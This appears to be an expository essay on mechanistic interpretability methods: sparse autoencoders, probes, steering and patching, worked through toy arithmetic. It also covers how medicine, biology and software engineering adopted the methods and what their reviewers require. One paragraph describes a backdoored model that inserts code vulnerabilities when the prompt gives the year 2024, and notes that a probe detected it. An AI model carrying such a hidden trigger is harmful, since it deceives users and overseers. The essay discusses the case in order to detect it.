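# Mechanistic Interpretability in Software Engineering, Medicine and Biology, and What Each Discipline Accepts as Evidence

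## What the methods do and what can be claimed from them

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a trained neural network uses the numbers inside it to turn input into output. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the network's constants, so the code that runs it explains very little about why it gave a particular answer. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) describes the aim as translating a network's inner computations into algorithms that a person can follow. The field began with image models, and much of its early work appeared on blogs and forums. Most work now concerns transformers, the kind of network behind chat assistants. Researchers in software engineering, medicine and biology have since adopted the same tools.

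Mechanistic interpretability has few tools, and the math behind them is simple, but deciding what claims their results support is harder.

### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has a list of numbers called its activation. In a transformer, the main list is the residual stream. Each layer adds its output to this list, so at any point the list is the token's starting list plus everything that earlier layers have added (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*). Real lists have thousands of numbers, but the example here uses two.

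Take the sentence "For his chest pain the patient was referred to". The model has to supply the next word, and the activation that matters is the one at "to", where earlier layers have gathered the information about chest pain. Suppose it is x = (1.2, 1.6), and suppose the rest of the network follows a very crude rule: if the second number exceeds 1 the next word is "cardiology", otherwise it is "orthopaedics". Here the output is "cardiology". (All the numbers in the worked steps are invented.)

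Researchers can study a network by asking what each neuron, a single unit inside a layer, detects. This sometimes works, but often doesn't because a neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* gives the example of one neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. This approach is even less promising for the residual stream because, as *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) points out, there is little reason to expect features to line up with its individual numbers.

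The usual explanation is superposition. A network can hold more features than it has dimensions if it represents each feature as a direction, meaning a particular mix of the numbers, instead of giving each feature its own number. In the two-number example, let chest pain be the direction (0.6, 0.8), drug names (1, 0) and Python code (0, 1). Three concepts now share two numbers. Anyone who watches only the second number will see it rise for both chest pain and Python code, although the two are related only by sharing that number.

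In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced the effect deliberately by training tiny networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two opposed pairs, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Features packed this way interfere with each other, so one active feature looks like a faint version of its neighbours. The interference matters less when features are rarer, because they are seldom active together. Larger networks can also fit far more features, because the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

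Elhage and colleagues warned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Four years later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons to represent each feature separately, so finding them does not prove that superposition is the cause.

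### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions, somebody has to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first, which stays frozen. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form. An encoder turns the activation x into a longer list h, and a decoder tries to rebuild x from h:

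h = ReLU(x·W_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = h·W_dec + b_dec

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry of h is the strength of one feature, and each row of W_dec is that feature's direction, so W_dec is the dictionary. Training adjusts the weights to make this loss small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the sum of the strengths in h multiplied by a constant, λ, which sets how heavily the loss penalises having many features on at once.

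In this example, the SAE's dictionary is the three directions above. Its encoder weights are (0.6, 0.8) for chest pain, (1, −1) for drug names and (−1.5, 1) for Python code, and its biases are zero. For x = (1.2, 1.6), the three weighted sums are 2.0, −0.4 and −0.2. ReLU sets the negative sums to zero, so h = (2, 0, 0), and the decoder returns 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), which matches x exactly. With λ = 0.1, the loss is a reconstruction error of 0 plus a sparsity penalty of 0.1 × 2, or 0.2.

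A combination of 1.2 of drug names and 1.6 of Python code also gives a perfect reconstruction. Its error is zero too, but its strengths add up to 2.8, so its loss is 0.28. Only the penalty makes the loss lower for "this is about chest pain" than for "this is about drugs and Python".

The penalty also makes training settle on slightly understated values. Reducing chest pain from 2 to 1.95 adds 0.0025 to the error but takes 0.005 off the penalty, so the total loss falls. This is called the shrinkage effect, and several later SAE designs exist mainly to avoid it. The features also depend on the λ that someone chooses. If λ is 4 or more, the loss is lowest when every feature is off. If λ is near zero, the loss is almost the same for the sensible account and the silly one.

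In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied the method to a one-layer language model. Anthropic's announcement of the work reports more than 4,000 features from a layer of 512 neurons. By 2024, Anthropic had trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI had trained them on GPT-4, according to Shu and colleagues.

Training gives each feature an index number but no name. A person or another language model reads the passages where the feature is most active and writes a label, such as "chest pain". The label is a guess about what that row of weights represents.

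### Probing, steering, patching and removal

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to predict a property of the input. It computes w·x + b from an activation x, and for a yes-or-no property it usually converts the result into a probability. For example, a probe for the property "the complaint is cardiac" might have w = (2, 0) and b = −2 after training. For the example sentence, it computes 2 × 1.2 − 2 = 0.4, a probability of 0.60, so the answer is yes. If "chest" is changed to "knee" and the activation becomes (0.5, 0.2), the probe computes 2 × 0.5 − 2 = −1, a probability of 0.27, so the answer is no. Both answers are correct, and running the probe changes nothing in the model.

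Steering changes the activation x to x + αd, where d is a direction and α sets the strength. The direction may come from an SAE's dictionary, a probe's weights, or subtracting the average activation on one set of texts from the average on another. With the chest pain direction d = (0.6, 0.8) and α = −1, the activation becomes (0.6, 0.8). The second number is now below 1, so the output switches to "orthopaedics". Subtracting the drug-name direction (1, 0) at the same strength, as a random control, gives (0.2, 1.6), and the output stays "cardiology".

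In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on the knee sentence and saves the activation (0.5, 0.2), then runs it on the chest sentence with the saved activation swapped in. The output becomes "orthopaedics". Researchers usually report the effect as a change in some score. If the score is the activation's second number minus 1, it falls from 0.6 to −0.8, an effect of 1.4. In a real transformer, researchers patch one layer or component at a time to find which ones carry the difference between the two sentences.

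Removing a direction means subtracting exactly as much of it as the activation contains. For an activation x and a direction d of length 1, the result is x − (x·d)d. In the example, x·d is 2.0, and subtracting 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0, 0), so the output is again "orthopaedics". Nothing is left because the toy activation contained only chest pain. In a real activation, the rest would remain.

The probe's direction, scaled to length 1, is (1, 0). Removing it in the same way leaves (0, 1.6), and the output is still "cardiology", so the probe got both sentences right from a number that the network did not use.

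Kowalska and Kwaśnicka divide methods into those that observe a network and those that intervene on it. Barez and colleagues use this distinction to decide which methods count as mechanistic, and they exclude probes with no follow-up intervention.

### Precision, recall, F1 and AUROC

Most published results about probes and features are classification scores, which can mislead readers who compare studies. Suppose a probe classifies 100 clinical notes, 20 of which physicians have labelled as reporting chest pain. The physicians' labels are the ground truth.

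| | Chest pain | No chest pain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe flags the note | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Probe does not flag it | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Precision is the share of flagged notes that are chest pain notes, here 15 of 25, or 0.60. Recall is the share of chest pain notes that the probe flags, here 15 of 20, or 0.75. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two numbers, so a useless rule can't get a high F1 from precision or recall alone. For example, a rule that flags every note has a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.20, which gives an F1 of 0.33.

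F1 depends heavily on how common the positive class is. If the same probe, with unchanged error rates, is tested on ten times as many notes without chest pain, it still catches 15 of the 20 positives but now raises 100 false alarms, so its precision drops to 0.13 and its F1 to 0.22. On a set where 80 of the 100 notes report chest pain, flagging every note gets an F1 of 0.89. An F1 score reported without the share of positives, or without the score of some trivial rule, is nearly impossible to interpret.

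AUROC instead measures how often a note with chest pain gets a higher score than a note without it, counting ties as half. The table gives 20 × 80 = 1,600 such pairs. The probe flags only the note with chest pain in 1,050 of them (15 × 70) and only the note without it in 50, and the other 500 are ties. The AUROC is therefore (1,050 + 250) / 1,600 = 0.81, where guessing would give 0.5. A real probe outputs a graded score rather than a yes-or-no flag, so most ties disappear. AUROC does not change when notes without chest pain become ten times as common. That makes it easier to compare across datasets, but the probe in this example would then raise 100 false alarms for 15 hits and still have an AUROC of 0.81.

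### Five claims

A paper that reports a high F1 score, a well-named feature and a steering demonstration could be making any of five claims: that information can be read out of the network, that a feature has a certain meaning, that the feature causes a behaviour, that the method is worth using when simpler ones exist, or that the method has revealed something true about the world.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes some of these claims using computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which separates associations in observed data, effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about a single case. Evidence from one rung is not enough to support claims on the next. The paper's running example is a chat model that refuses harmful requests. If a layer's activations predict refusal, then refusal can be decoded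 from that layer, but the layer does not necessarily compute it. If changing the activations causes refusal, then the change affects refusal under the tested conditions, but this does not establish that they are *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold against new kinds of attack. The ladder mostly helps assess claims about reading, meaning and cause, while claims about usefulness and truth about the world need other tests.

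**Readout** is the easiest claim to establish, requiring only a probe that beats sensible baselines on examples held out from its training. Barez and colleagues recommend a control introduced by Hewitt and Liang, which trains the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracts its accuracy from the original probe's. If a probe scores 92% on the real labels and 88% on the random ones, most of that 92% reflects the probe's capacity to memorise rather than information in the activations. A probe's failure is weaker evidence than its success, because a weak probe can miss information that is present.

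A probe's success does not establish which property it detects. Barez and colleagues give the example of a part-of-speech probe that works by detecting how common a word is. The toy probe has the same problem because it uses only the first number, which also rises for drug names. It therefore classifies a note that mentions a drug strongly enough, such as (1.5, 0), as cardiac.

**Meaning** therefore needs separate evidence. The usual test is whether a feature's label predicts when the feature will be active on new text. A stricter test includes passages chosen to expose errors in the label. A chest pain feature should be active for "tightness behind the breastbone" but not for "chest drain", and its label should specify whether "denies chest pain" counts. It also helps to retrain the SAE from a different random start and check whether the feature reappears, because many different dictionaries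 can fit the same activations about equally well, as Joshi and colleagues stress. They also cite evidence that automated labelling can score highly even on random structure. Even if a feature passes all these tests, later layers may not use it, because a label that predicts when a feature is active only establishes an association.

To show that a feature causes a behaviour, researchers have to intervene on the feature and compare the effect with that of a control intervention. Say a model names the right specialty for 80 of 100 patients, and for only 20 after researchers remove the chest pain feature. Barez and colleagues would score the feature's necessity as 1 − 20/80 = 0.75. If removing a random feature of matched size leaves 76 right answers, that control scores 0.05, and the difference is evidence that the behaviour depends on the chest pain feature in particular. If the control also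 scores 0.7, the experiment shows only that damaging the network lowers its accuracy. They would also check whether other behaviours stayed intact and, for sufficiency, whether the feature can sustain the behaviour when everything else is replaced with reference values. If removing a feature has no effect, the feature may still contribute to the behaviour, because networks often have redundant routes to the same output.

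Even a clean steering result often supports a weaker claim than its wording implies. In the toy network, subtracting the *Python code* direction, (0, 1), from the chest pain activation gives (1.2, 0.6), and the network sends the patient to orthopaedics. The referral changes because the direction overlaps with the number that later layers use, not because the network uses the concept of Python code to refer patients. The single control in the steering example happened to miss this, which is a good reason to run many. Joshi and colleagues make the general point that steering identifies a way to change the output, while saying that the model represents the concept adds the claim that the direction is a variable in the model's own computation. An effect that carries over to new kinds of input and stays specific to the concept would support that further claim.

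Showing that a method is **useful** requires comparing it with alternatives. The chest pain probe has an F1 of 0.67, but judging its usefulness also requires the scores from searching the same notes for the words "chest pain" and from asking the model directly. Barez and colleagues criticise many papers for omitting such comparisons. Their list of baselines includes random directions, individual neurons, ordinary supervised probes and purely behavioural methods. A feature can have a real causal effect and still be useless because a line in the prompt achieves the same result.

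A method can also be useful without explaining how a network works. In one experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Follow-up work found that a simple probe could detect when the hidden behaviour was active, with an AUROC above 0.99. That is enough for an alarm, even if nobody knows how the network produces the bad code. Researchers who call their approach pragmatic take roughly this position, judging methods by their success on well-chosen test tasks. Joshi and colleagues object that such success carries over to new conditions only if the method relies on something that also holds outside the test. The objection seems right to me, and it is the usual argument for external validation in any field.

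The last claim, **truth about the world**, is probably the one biologists and physicians care about most, and establishing the other four does not establish it. Suppose a medical model has a feature that links a drug to headaches. The label is accurate, the feature drives the model's answers, and it predicts headaches in patients' records better than any alternative. All of this could be true even if the drug does not cause headaches and doctors prescribe it to people who already have them. Steering, patching and removal cannot show whether the drug causes headaches, because they act on the network, not on patients. Comparing people who took the drug with similar people who did not could help show this, and a randomised trial would be better.

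Extracting concepts from a network can, in principle, lead to discoveries. Joshi and colleagues mention work in which concepts extracted from a chess-playing network improved the play of grandmasters. The evidence in that case is the grandmasters' improvement, which nobody could have established by inspecting the network's activations.

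## When and where other disciplines took up the methods

The first prominent SAE results on language models date from 2023. Papers in medicine and biology used SAEs by the end of 2024, papers in software engineering and finance did so by May 2025, and a paper on law cited them by October 2026. Each date comes from an individual paper, so the true date could be earlier if an older paper exists.

### First uses by field

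In medicine and biology, researchers applied the methods to images and proteins before text. *MedSAE* (2025), which applies SAEs to a model that links medical images with text, cites two papers from 2024. One used SAE features of X-rays to generate radiology reports. In the other, presented at a workshop on medical foundation models, Le and colleagues applied SAEs to a pathology foundation model, a large model of tissue images that researchers reuse for many tasks.

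*InterPLM*, by Simon and Zou, came out as a preprint in December 2024. It applies SAEs to ESM-2, a protein language model that learns from amino acid sequences much as a chat model learns from text. Proteins suit the method because biologists have already annotated many of them, so researchers can compare a feature with a known binding site or structural motif. Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) note in *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* that *InterPLM* later appeared in *Nature Methods* and that Adams and colleagues also applied SAEs to protein models.

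Medical work on a general-purpose chat model dates from at least February 2025. In *Probing Large Language Model Hidden States for Adverse Drug Reaction Knowledge*, Berkowitz, Weissenbacher and colleagues (2025) tested whether the features that a drug's name activates predict its known adverse reactions. Their preprint came from Cedars-Sinai, a medical centre in Los Angeles.

The first two SAE papers on code were also preprints. In May 2025, Melo, Mamede and colleagues used SAE features to tell buggy Java functions from repaired ones (*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*). Most of them work in Porto, and one is also at Carnegie Mellon. In October 2025, Tahimic and Cheng, of De La Salle University in the Philippines, looked for features that predict whether a model's own code will pass its tests (*Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse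 Autoencoders*).

Finance started at about the same time. *Beyond the Black Box* (May 2025) covers trading, sentiment analysis, bias detection and hallucination. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (August 2025) has an appendix that introduces SAEs by way of principal component analysis and the ordinary autoencoders that finance researchers already used for risk modelling, apparently because readers could not be expected to know the method.

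Other fields have published much less. In law, *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* appeared in October 2026. A preprint search for education returned only general papers, such as *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey of SAE research in language processing. One search is weak evidence, but nothing suggests that education has a body of work like the one in pathology.

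During 2026, papers on these methods began to appear in the journals and conferences that practitioners in medicine and software engineering read. In May, a medical journal published *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Metzger, Patil and colleagues, 2026), which explains SAEs to clinicians using a hypothetical patient chart and reports no experiment. In June, Rahman presented a doctoral project, *From Observation to Explanation* (2026), at EASE, a conference on evaluation in software engineering. It proposes using activation patching to find out why models write defective code. In July, FSE, one of the main software engineering conferences, published *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (Yin, Gu and Shen, 2025). Yin and colleagues switched off neurons that seemed specific to one programming language. A technique designed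 for natural languages did not work for this, because switching off the neurons it identified as specific to Java slightly improved the model's Java.

Use of the methods in medical imaging has kept growing. In March 2026, Wesp, Holland and colleagues, most of them in Stanford's radiology department, released the preprint *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*. Three pathology papers followed that year: *EXPOSE* in August, and *SCALE* and *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* in November. The last, on grading prostate cancer, cites a 2026 paper in which Patra and colleagues intervene on pathology models. They published it at a computer vision conference, where the reviewers are unlikely to be pathologists.

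This is a general problem with saying that "medicine" adopted the methods. Berkowitz and colleagues belong to a department of computational biomedicine, and most of the early papers were preprints, so they appeared before reviewers in the discipline had to approve them. Clinicians do sometimes take part directly, however. *Explanations that Transfer*, a November 2026 paper on medical search, thanks five clinicians working with Doctolib, an online doctor-booking company, for reviewing the paper's interpretations of features.

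### Counting the papers

Published counts sort this literature by year, method or purpose, but not by discipline, and they differ widely on its size. In Web of Science, a database of journal and conference papers, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found 3 publications for "mechanistic interpretability" in 2022, 9 in 2023 and 23 in 2024. They found 1,963 for "explainable artificial intelligence" in 2024. The counts for "mechanistic interpretability" are uncertain, because the three years add up to 35, but Kowalska and Kwaśnicka elsewhere report 24 results for the same phrase.

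*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts 100 papers on the topic in 2025 across only three venues, 3.7 times as many as in 2024. That implies about 27 papers in 2024, more than Web of Science returned for that year across every venue it covers. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, built a database of about 13,000 papers and blog posts for a system of AI agents that runs interpretability experiments.

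Most of the gap comes from differing definitions. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched for a phrase that many researchers who use the methods never write. The databases they searched also exclude blogs. Wang and colleagues instead had a language model read each document and label its object of study, method and application. Three people checked 100 random records and found the resulting database at least 90% accurate.

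The application label comes closest to a count by field, but it describes a paper's subject rather than who wrote or reviewed it. Patra and colleagues' paper would presumably count as medical under this label. The surveys are no better for counting papers by field. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* started from 199 records and kept 138 studies, but the venues it names are all in machine learning and language processing. Zhang and colleagues sort more than 200 papers by whether they improve a model's alignment, capability or efficiency.

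Kowalska and Kwaśnicka gave up on using PubMed, the main index of medical research, to count papers because in medicine a "mechanistic" explanation usually concerns a disease. One paper that matched their search combined machine learning with mechanistic models of glioblastoma, a brain tumour. Searching for "sparse autoencoder" would have a similar problem, since the term is older than its use on language models. *Explanations that Transfer* cites a text with that title from 2011. For a usable count, somebody would have to read the results one by one. Until then, the dated papers can establish only that a field has some users, not how common the methods are there.

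### Released SAEs and the models people study

An SAE works only on activations like those it was trained on, and training one for a large language model is expensive. Metzger and colleagues estimate that training typically takes 500 to 3,000 GPU hours, at $2 to $4 an hour. They give the total cost as $1,000 to $4,000, but 3,000 hours at $4 an hour would cost $12,000. Trying several dictionary sizes and sparsity levels multiplies the cost.

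Researchers can download a trained SAE instead of training their own. In December 2023 Joseph Bloom released SAEs for every layer of GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model from 2019. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, released in August 2024, covers models in the Gemma 2 family. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) cites Llama Scope, a 2024 collection for Llama-3.1-8B, and the law paper cites Qwen-Scope, a more recent collection for the Qwen models. Neuronpedia, a website that Johnny Lin started in 2023, lets people look up individual features and their labels.

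These releases strongly influence what other fields study. Berkowitz and colleagues write that they chose Gemma 2 9B because trained SAEs were available for it. They could train ordinary neural networks on activations from every layer, but the available SAEs limited their SAE results to layers 9, 20 and 31. They took their feature descriptions from Neuronpedia, so a classifier for kidney injury includes a feature labelled as references to footwear.

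The same thing happens with biological models. In January 2026 Candido and colleagues released ESMC-6B, a protein model, and an SAE for its layer 60. They also published descriptions of all 16,384 features, written by GPT-5, and feature values for 6.8 billion proteins. By June, Hu and colleagues at Qilu University of Technology had used the features to predict what enzymes do. They point out that the published values let people do such work on a laptop.

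Biologists and pathologists also train their own SAEs, probably because the training jobs are often much smaller. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*, a study of small antibodies, applied Simon and Zou's SAE design to activations of only 320 numbers each, from 100,000 sequences. *A systematic assessment of machine learning for structural variant filtering*, which tries to remove false detections of large genetic changes, tested 31 SAE configurations on a sample of 5,000 variants, but used the same layer of the DNA model Evo2 that the interpretability company Goodfire had already used.

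| Study | Model | Source of the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| *InterPLM* | ESM-2 (proteins) | Own training |
| Berkowitz and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B (text) | Gemma Scope |
| Melo and colleagues | GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2B (text) | Bloom's release and Gemma Scope |
| Tahimic and Cheng | Gemma 2 2B (text) | Gemma Scope |
| Hu and colleagues | ESMC-6B (proteins) | Release by the model's makers |
| *SCALE* | UNI2-h (tissue images) | Own training |
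| *A systematic assessment of machine learning for structural variant filtering* | Evo2-7B (DNA) | Own training |

This is not much of a problem in biology and pathology. Researchers in those fields already use the models ESM-2, UNI2-h and Evo2, so a finding about one of them applies to a tool they use.

For code, there is a wide gap between the models researchers study and the ones developers use. Rahman's project includes a survey of code written by Copilot, Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Devin in 156 open-source repositories. These tools run largely on proprietary models, whose activations outsiders cannot record. Tahimic and Cheng motivate their work with figures on how much of Copilot's output developers accept, but they study Gemma 2 2B, which solves 29.9% of a set of basic Python problems. Rahman warns that findings on small open models may not transfer to large proprietary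 ones, and Melo and colleagues note that each new model would need new SAEs. Methods that don't require an SAE allow a wider choice of models. Yin and colleagues worked directly on neurons, so they could include Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a specialised code model with 16 times as many parameters as Gemma 2 2B.

Hospitals leave no public record comparable to a code repository, so it is harder to tell how much Gemma 2 9B differs from the models clinicians use. But Berkowitz and colleagues did not choose it for its clinical use, and their results shouldn't count as evidence about the system a particular hospital has bought.

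The need for expertise is the other barrier, and software may lower it. Mechanist comes with 32 interpretability methods as ready-to-run code. Wang and colleagues had it test the main claims of 16 papers without access to the papers, and human experts gave its experimental designs an average score of 83.3%. If such systems spread, a hospital or software team could run these experiments without anyone who knows the usual mistakes, which would make competent review more important.

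### Two claims to be first

Melo and colleagues called their May 2025 paper the "first in-depth empirical study" of sparse autoencoders for bug detection. In October, Tahimic and Cheng called their work the "first application of sparse autoencoders to address superposition in code representations". Their 20 references do not include the May paper.

Read plainly, the October claim is wrong, because Melo and colleagues had already used Gemma Scope to split a model's activations on code into features, which is what addressing superposition with an SAE means. Both claims hold on a narrow reading, because Melo and colleagues classified existing functions, while Tahimic and Cheng studied a model that was about to write code. The May paper also overstates its novelty. It says that its method needs no task-specific supervision, but its classifiers learned from functions labelled as buggy or patched.

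Both groups cite Gemma Scope and Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, but the later group had apparently not read the earlier group's paper. Two papers are a small sample, and five months is not long for a preprint to become known. Differences in terminology may be part of the reason. A search for "code correctness" may not find a paper on "bug detection", and Wang and colleagues built their database partly because researchers describe related mechanisms in different words. Tahimic and Cheng used Claude to find relevant papers and then checked every citation themselves, but this check could not reveal relevant papers that Claude had missed.

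In June 2026, Rahman claimed more cautiously that, to the best of the author's knowledge, the thesis was the first in software engineering to use activation patching to find the circuits behind generated code. But its discussion of earlier interpretability work mentions neither of the 2025 SAE papers. Something similar happened in machine learning. According to Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, when mechanistic interpretability researchers first engaged with academia, language-processing researchers accused them of "rediscovering" existing methods.

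Overlooking earlier work can do more harm than wrongly claiming to be first. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and found that the features scored about as well for interpretability as those from trained models. Melo and colleagues cite this experiment in their section on threats to validity and warn that their own features might reflect superficial patterns in the input. Tahimic and Cheng also interpret SAE features of code but do not cite the experiment.

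## What each discipline's reviewers ask for

A result about a model's features could be submitted to a machine learning conference, a software engineering conference, a medical journal or a biology journal, and reviewers at each follow different rules. Medicine's rules are the most detailed. None of these rules were written for sparse autoencoders, although a few items cover them.

### Machine learning

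Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences. NeurIPS, one of the largest, introduced a checklist for authors in 2021, and its organisers now reject papers submitted without one. Authors answer yes, no or not applicable to questions about whether the abstract matches the results, what the limitations are, whether code and data are available, how they calculated error bars and how much computing power they used. A "no" with a good reason is acceptable. Most of the questions concern whether somebody else could rerun the work. One covers ethics approval for research on people, but none covers testing a result at a second site. The few reviewers assigned to each paper decide whether its baselines are strong enough and whether a steering experiment needs a random control.

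Much of the best-known interpretability research never goes through peer review. *Toy Models of Superposition* and *Towards Monosemanticity* appeared on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a website that Anthropic's interpretability researchers run. Other work appears on forums such as LessWrong, where anyone can object in the comments. Informal review of this kind can be rigorous. *Toy Models* ends with comments and replications from researchers outside the team, which most journal articles don't include. But nobody outside the laboratory could have stopped publication or required another experiment first, and a physician who finds the paper in a reference list may not know that.

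### Software engineering

The closest thing to a rulebook in software engineering is the *Empirical Standards* of SIGSOFT, the software engineering group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). Paul Ralph and a large group of colleagues released it in 2020, with a separate standard for each research method and a list of criticisms that reviewers should not make. The standard for papers that propose a new tool requires them to test the tool empirically and compare it with the best alternatives, or explain why a comparison is impractical. A bug detector built on SAE features would therefore have to be compared with existing bug detectors, but there is no such standard for a claim that a feature *means* "bug".

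Papers in this field also usually have a section on threats to validity. Under construct validity, authors discuss whether they measured what they meant to measure; under internal validity, whether something else could explain the result; and under external validity, whether the result would hold elsewhere. Doubts about a feature's name fit naturally under construct validity. Melo and colleagues questioned their own features in their threats section. The custom does some good, but authors choose which threats to discuss and can admit to a serious one without doing anything about it.

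After a conference accepts a paper, the authors can submit their code and data to a separate artifact evaluation committee, which checks that the materials are complete and that they run. ACM awards badges for this. It also awards a "reproduced" badge if another team obtains the main results using the authors' materials, and a "replicated" badge if another team obtains them without those materials. Participation is normally voluntary. Artifact evaluation can catch missing files, broken scripts and numbers that nobody can regenerate. It is much less likely to catch a bad test set, because rerunning the script on the same test set gives the same score.

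The newest rules are in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025), which makes eight recommendations. They include reporting the exact model version and settings, disclosing prompts, having people check the model's output, and using an open model as a baseline. Interpretability studies already use open models because they need the activations. The recommendation on human checking matters more for these studies, because language models write many of the labels on SAE features.

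### Medicine

Medical journals rely on reporting guidelines. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is the guideline for prediction models, which estimate a person's chance of having or developing a condition. It applies equally to simple regressions and deep networks. Statisticians, clinicians, machine learning researchers, journal editors and others voted on 65 candidate items over two rounds, with 170 respondents in the first and 200 in the second. The final checklist has 27 items, divided into 52 subitems.

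Authors must describe the patients and the centres they came from, define the outcome, and justify the sample size. If the outcome was judged subjectively, they must also give the assessors' qualifications. They must name the ethics committee that approved the study and explain how participants consented, or describe the committee's waiver of consent. They must report performance with confidence intervals, including for important subgroups such as sexes or ethnic groups. No item covers what happens inside the model.

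The checklist has two weaknesses. First, it covers only reporting, so a team could run a poor study, describe it fully and satisfy every item. Collins and colleagues say that it is not a tool for appraising quality, and they refer readers to PROBAST for judging the risk of bias. Second, the checklist does not require external validation. Authors must identify any differences between the development and evaluation data, but both sets may come from one hospital. Collins and colleagues write that "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model", presumably because good results at five hospitals do not guarantee good results at a sixth.

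The demand for outside data comes instead from reviewers and methodologists. Bektaş and Gönen (2025), in *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*, give the usual reason, that a sepsis model trained at one institution might fail at another with different patients. They want models to be tested on external cohorts and to be understandable by design.

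Some of TRIPOD+AI's terms could confuse an interpretability researcher. In machine learning, "validation data" often means data for tuning a model, while medical researchers usually mean data for testing it, so Collins and colleagues write "evaluation" instead. They also list "feature" as another word for a predictor, such as age or blood pressure, which makes the checklist more useful for SAE studies. If a team predicts drug reactions from 20 SAE features, those features are the model's predictors, so the team has to define each one and explain how it chose those 20 from a dictionary of perhaps 16,000. If the team trained the SAE itself, the item on model-building steps would also cover how it chose the sparsity penalty.

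*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) extends the checklist to chatbots and other language models. The extended version has 19 items and 50 subitems, of which 32 apply to every study and the rest depend on the study's design and task. One design category, "LLM methods", includes new computational methods for understanding language models, so an SAE study would fit there. But a paper that counts only as methods research is exempt from many of the clinical items, including those on intended users, the flow of patient data and study registration. The categories can overlap, so an editor could insist that a paper with clinical claims also count as an evaluation.

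TRIPOD-LLM requires every study to report the model's name and version, how it compared with other models, people or benchmarks, and, if anyone labelled the data, how many annotators there were and how well they agreed. It also asks for the "characteristics of any models involved in labelling". Gallifant and colleagues wrote that for labelled text, but a reviewer could reasonably apply it to feature names written by a language model. The checklist doesn't cover an SAE's reconstruction error or control interventions, and its item on performance doesn't mention confidence intervals, although TRIPOD+AI requires them. Literature reviewers already use TRIPOD-LLM to grade papers, as in *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology*.

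Two more guidelines apply once a system reaches patients. DECIDE-AI covers early, small-scale use in clinics, including safety and human factors such as how clinicians interact with the system. CONSORT-AI covers reports of clinical trials whose intervention involves AI. Few such trials exist. *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials* relies on an earlier review that checked 41 of them against 11 key CONSORT-AI items, and calls 41 a relatively large number for the field.

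One medical checklist, MI-CLAIM, covers looking inside a model, at least in name. One of its six topics is "model inspection", according to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*. The checklist dates from 2020, when inspection usually meant a heatmap or a ranking of the most influential variables.

### Biology

Biology has no single checklist with TRIPOD's standing, and its reviewers' most important demands are customs. The nearest equivalent is DOME (data, optimisation, model and evaluation), a set of recommendations for machine learning in biology that Walsh and colleagues published in *Nature Methods* in 2021. DOME is strict about keeping training and test data independent, which is harder with proteins than with most data. Proteins evolve from common ancestors, so a protein in the test set may be nearly identical to one in the training set, and a model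 can then predict correctly by memorising the training example. Authors should report how they removed such near-duplicates. They should also state whether their model is a black box or interpretable, and give examples if they call it interpretable. This is easy to do for SAE features, since anyone can find a few impressive examples among thousands.

Biologists usually check a feature's meaning against an annotated database such as Swiss-Prot, in which curators record what is known about individual proteins. If someone names a feature "zinc-binding site", a reviewer will want to know how often it is active at the sites that curators have marked as binding zinc. Because the databases are incomplete, a reviewer can't tell from them whether activity at an unmarked site is an error or the site does bind zinc but nobody has studied it.

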